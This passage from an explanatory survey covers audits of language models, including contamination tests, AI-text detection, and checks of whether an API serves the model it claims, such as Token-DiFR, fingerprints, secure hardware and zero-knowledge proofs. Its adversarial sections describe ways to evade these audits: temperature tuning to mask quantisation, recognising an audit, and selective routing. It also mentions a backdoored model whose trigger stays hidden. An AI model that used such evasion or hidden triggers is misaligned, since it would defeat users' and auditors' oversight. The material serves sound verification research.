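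Many APIs don't return the token probabilities that most of these designs need. Audits of closed models are therefore mostly limited to designs that work with ordinary answers, and these designs don't work for texts that are already public.

The record of the random choice also has to exist before anyone scores the candidates. If a newspaper could choose its "printed" number after seeing the model's ranking, it could always pick the winner. A published page shows which number was printed, but a training order is private, so the developer would need to deposit a copy with someone else in advance. Many developers don't want to reveal what they trained on, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

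## What can a dishonest party exploit, and which checks withstand it?

Random choices, such as those used to create canaries, protect an audit against wrong guesses about how an innocent case would score. An audit can still fail if the party being audited knows how it works and adapts. Students, developers and API providers can exploit some of the same weaknesses because all four audits judge text by its probability under a model.

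### Different models can share an average

Many tests reduce a text, or a batch of responses, to its average surprisal. Quantising a model usually raises the average surprisal of its output under the genuine model, but a provider can lower it again by changing the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a test based on average surprisal did little better than chance. The test may have failed partly because it treated only high averages as suspicious. The adjusted model averaged 0.46, below the genuine model's 0.51, so a test for deviations in both directions might have caught it. A provider that matched the average more closely would pass that test too.

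This weakness affects identity tests most directly. It also affects detection, because edited machine text can have the same average surprisal as human writing. In membership and contamination tests, an average over a whole book or benchmark can hide training on a few passages or questions.

### The audited party can run the same model

A public reference model lets other people repeat the audit, but it also lets the audited party compute its score in advance. A student can score an essay before handing it in. An API provider can always do this, because an identity test uses the weights of the model the provider claims to serve. Karvonen and colleagues expect that searching for responses with good scores would usually cost a provider too much to be attractive. Developers are in the strongest position because they own the target model and can run published membership and contamination tests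 before release. They may not even need to adapt to these tests, because later training can hide contamination while leaving much of the inflation in benchmark scores.

Keeping the reference model secret would make this harder in detection and membership tests, but then outsiders could not check the auditor's work. In an identity test, secrecy is impossible because everyone knows which model the provider claims to serve.

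If an organisation used one reference model for several audits, the audits would probably fail on the same texts, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. For example, if the model predicted Latvian badly and stood in for a chatbot in a test for machine-written text, it would make machine-written Latvian look human. As the baseline in a membership test, the same model would make Latvian articles seem harder to predict than they are, so a target model that predicts Latvian well would appear to have been trained on them. Using a different reference model for each audit would reduce the overlap, but the auditor would have to calibrate each model separately.

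### Dishonesty can be selective

A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise an audit and answer it honestly. *Trust from afar* studies this problem using altered versions of GPT-2. A system that switched between models passed a test made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge from a more varied set exposed it. A model with a hidden trigger behaved normally on every ordinary set of challenges, but a single query designed to look for triggers exposed it. The choice of challenges mattered more than the kind of alteration. The paper concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a provider that switches models for the audit.

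Partial dishonesty affects all four tasks. A student can have a chatbot write two paragraphs of an essay, and a developer can train on a few of a publisher's articles or a fraction of a benchmark. A dishonest party that recognises the audit is mainly a problem for identity tests, but it could also spoil a membership or contamination test that queries the target model through an API. Recognising the audit doesn't affect detection, because the text is already finished when the teacher scores it.

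### How detectors hold up on altered text

For their benchmark of March 2026, Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite machine-written answers to sound more human, first lightly and then heavily. They used 200 answers from each of their two datasets and compared every version with the same 200 human answers. These are the AUROCs on the first dataset for five classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers:

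| Classifier | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Light rewriting usually made the texts easier to detect, perhaps because the Qwen model added patterns of its own. DistilBERT was an exception, with its AUROC falling from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues write that there were none. After heavy rewriting, the share of machine texts detected at the usual cut-off fell from 99.5% to 67.5% for DistilBERT and from 100% to 91% for RoBERTa.

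The share of machine texts a detector catches can be misleading without its false-positive rate. On the second dataset, DeBERTa caught every original machine text, but its AUROC was only 0.525 because it gave most human texts high scores too.

We can infer little from these results about scoring under a reference model, because the benchmark gives results for its perplexity detectors only on unaltered text. The closest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues' mixture of edited and unedited texts, on which a trained classifier caught twice as many machine texts as Binoculars did. The rewriting model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might evade the classifiers more often.

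### Are software tests of identity unreliable?

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested identity checks under adversarial conditions and concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on text needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Tests on log-probabilities failed because an honest provider's values also vary between runs.

Later text tests can do better than this. *API-TAIL* usually detected a provider that sent a tenth of 200 requests to a substitute, although it almost always missed one closely related model on long responses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's responses with statistical fingerprints of known models. This method covers both complete replacement and mixed routing, and can identify the likely substitute and estimate how often the reseller uses it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reduces the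 number of queries by starting with a small pilot that predicts how difficult the audit will be. The auditor then reuses the pilot's responses in the main test.

*AgentProv* (2026) tests which tool a model chooses in a given situation. Small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice, so an honest provider's system prompt is less likely to cause a false accusation than it is in a text test. The method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested, which measures its power but not its false positive rate.

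The objection about varying log-probabilities is also too broad, since Chauvin and colleagues overcame the variation by averaging repeated readings.

But these results don't show that the tests would still work against a provider that adapts to them. In the evaluation of *API-TAIL*, for example, the substitute models gave ordinary responses that nobody had tuned to pass the test. So Cai and colleagues' conclusion is too strong when a provider is quietly cutting costs, but still reasonable when the provider knows the test or recognises the audit.

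### Checking the exact token

Most identity tests check whether responses are typical of the claimed model, and many different responses can pass. Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al., ICML 2026) leaves a provider much less freedom because it checks whether the provider returned the tokens that the genuine model would have chosen with a particular random seed.

Many serving programs choose tokens with the Gumbel-Max rule. The model gives each candidate i a raw score ℓ_i, or logit. The program draws a random number g_i for each candidate from a Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature T, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

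z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Over many draws, this picks each candidate exactly as often as ordinary sampling at that temperature. But the seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the seed and the weights can repeat the choice.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The logarithms of these probabilities can serve as the logits:

| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total |
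|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.36 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Second | −1.61 | 1.90 | 0.29 |
| Third | −2.30 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

With this seed, the genuine model returns the second candidate. The verifier calculates the totals in one pass over the finished response, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. For each token, the verifier then computes

margin = total of the verifier's token − total of the provider's token

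The margin is 0 if the provider also returned the second candidate and 0.45 if it returned the first. A likelihood test would not flag the first candidate, because it is the most probable of the three.

Rounding differences can make two honest machines disagree when the top two totals are almost tied, but the margin is then tiny. A different model produces larger margins more often. Karvonen and colleagues cap each margin, average the margins over many tokens, and compare the result with averages from honest runs.

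An honest provider's tokens match exactly over 98% of the time, but a 4-bit version still matches at 92% or 93% of positions, because most tokens are easy to predict. One short sentence therefore proves little. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of their three models:

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
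| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache holds the model's calculations for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory. At 300 tokens, the AUROC for 4-bit weights is just above 0.999. Plain cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the provider's tokens, needs no shared seed but takes about five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantisation. Token-DiFR still detected quantisation when the researchers adjusted the temperature to hide it. The adjusted 4-bit Llama model matched 93% of tokens, compared with 99% for honest copies.

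### What Token-DiFR needs from the provider

At a temperature of zero, the program uses no random numbers and always picks the top candidate, so any customer can test an open model today without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that a provider runs a different configuration, but it doesn't prove cheating.

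A provider could pass such checks by serving the genuine model only at a temperature of zero. Shared seeds prevent this because the customer can check any logged request afterwards. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, 44 randomly chosen requests will include at least one of them with 99% probability. But with a false-positive rate of 1% per response, 44 honest responses would produce at least one false flag 36% of the time, so a customer who checks responses individually needs a stricter cut-off and longer responses.

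The method requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to use a sampling rule that they know. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

### When honest hardware varies

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Token-DiFR worked almost as well when the honest runs used a mix of GPUs and serving programs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was noisier. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on what else the server is processing. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change when the provider and verifier used the same equipment, but 10,000 were not enough when the honest runs included two types of GPU, as in the table. Plain cross-entropy did detect that change, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend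 monitoring several scores together.

The results for this model also depend on which runs count as honest. With Hugging Face's software, the genuine model matched only 95% of tokens. Leaving aside tokens that the sampling filters excluded, its average margin was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to accept as noise and left those runs out of the main comparison. An auditor who accepted them would probably find 4-bit quantisation much harder to detect.

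### Fingerprints, secure hardware and proofs

Other checks require more from the provider, and they too mainly serve identity tests. Proof that a certain model produced an answer doesn't show who wrote a student's essay or what the model trained on. At most, a publisher can use it to confirm that a membership test examined the right model.

| Check | What passing it shows | Cost | Cooperation and trust |
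|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR with a shared seed | The tokens match what the claimed model would choose | One pass over the response by the verifier | The provider accepts the customer's seed, and the verifier has the weights |
| Activation fingerprints | The claimed model processed the response | One pass by the verifier, plus up to about 30 bytes per token | The provider changes its software, and the verifier has the weights |
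| Secure hardware | Approved software produced the response | A few per cent of speed or less | The provider uses suitable chips, and the customer trusts their manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A fixed set of weights produced the response | Far more computation than the response itself | The provider generates the proofs but keeps its weights secret |

Activation fingerprints compare activations, the numbers a network computes internally. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies its activations a for a token by a random matrix P and sends the much shorter list f = P × a. The verifier runs the claimed model on the same text, compresses its own activations with the same matrix, and measures the distance between the two lists. The compression roughly preserves distances, so the verifier can quickly detect a different model. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantisation with an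 AUROC above 0.999 from 2 tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint.

A provider could write a response with another model and then run the genuine model over it to obtain valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as honest service, but it might still save the provider money, because they estimate that processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating one.

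Secure hardware protects a program from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a customer can trace the signature to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). If that software also checks the weights against a published hash, the customer knows which model is answering. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1 this way in *Attestable Audits* (2025), so users could confirm they were talking to the model that passed. The developer could keep the weights secret from the auditor, who could keep the questions secret from the developer.

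The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion. The slowdown may be greater for a provider that often switches models, since earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that switching took longer in secure mode. The survey also notes that chipmakers have given up some resistance to physical attacks to keep the slowdown low. This matters in an audit because the provider may own the machines.

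A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each answer that those weights produced the answer. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026, *zkComposer*).

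Suppose a provider claims that 2x + 3y + 1 adds up to 14 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The provider first adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 4x + 5. The verifier checks that the values of 4x + 5 at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 9, add up to 14. The verifier then picks a random x, say 7, where 4x + 5 gives 33. The provider sends the original formula with x set to 7, which is 3y + 15, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 33. The verifier then picks a random y, say 4, and confirms that 3y + 15 and the original formula both give 27. To defend a false total, the provider would have to send a false formula at some step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random value almost always exposes the false formula.

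These proofs have been slow to produce. An earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds on a 192-core machine to prove a 64-token computation by GPT-2, while the response took 0.095 seconds. Sanjaya and colleagues sped up proving by a factor of up to 6.84 by dividing the proof into parts that run in parallel, but the proof would still take more than 200 times as long as the response.

Newer systems that run on GPUs are much faster. The system in *Sable* (November 2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. That is 40 to 64 times faster than the older zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. The *Sable* proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and take 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token.

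In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes 803 seconds per token, but the figure *Sable* gives for zkLLM works out to 0.4 seconds per token, so the 803 seconds probably covered about 2,000 tokens together. The answer would then take about 13 minutes to prove. That is still too slow for every chat, but a provider could prove a random sample of its answers, as long as the customer picks the sample after receiving them.
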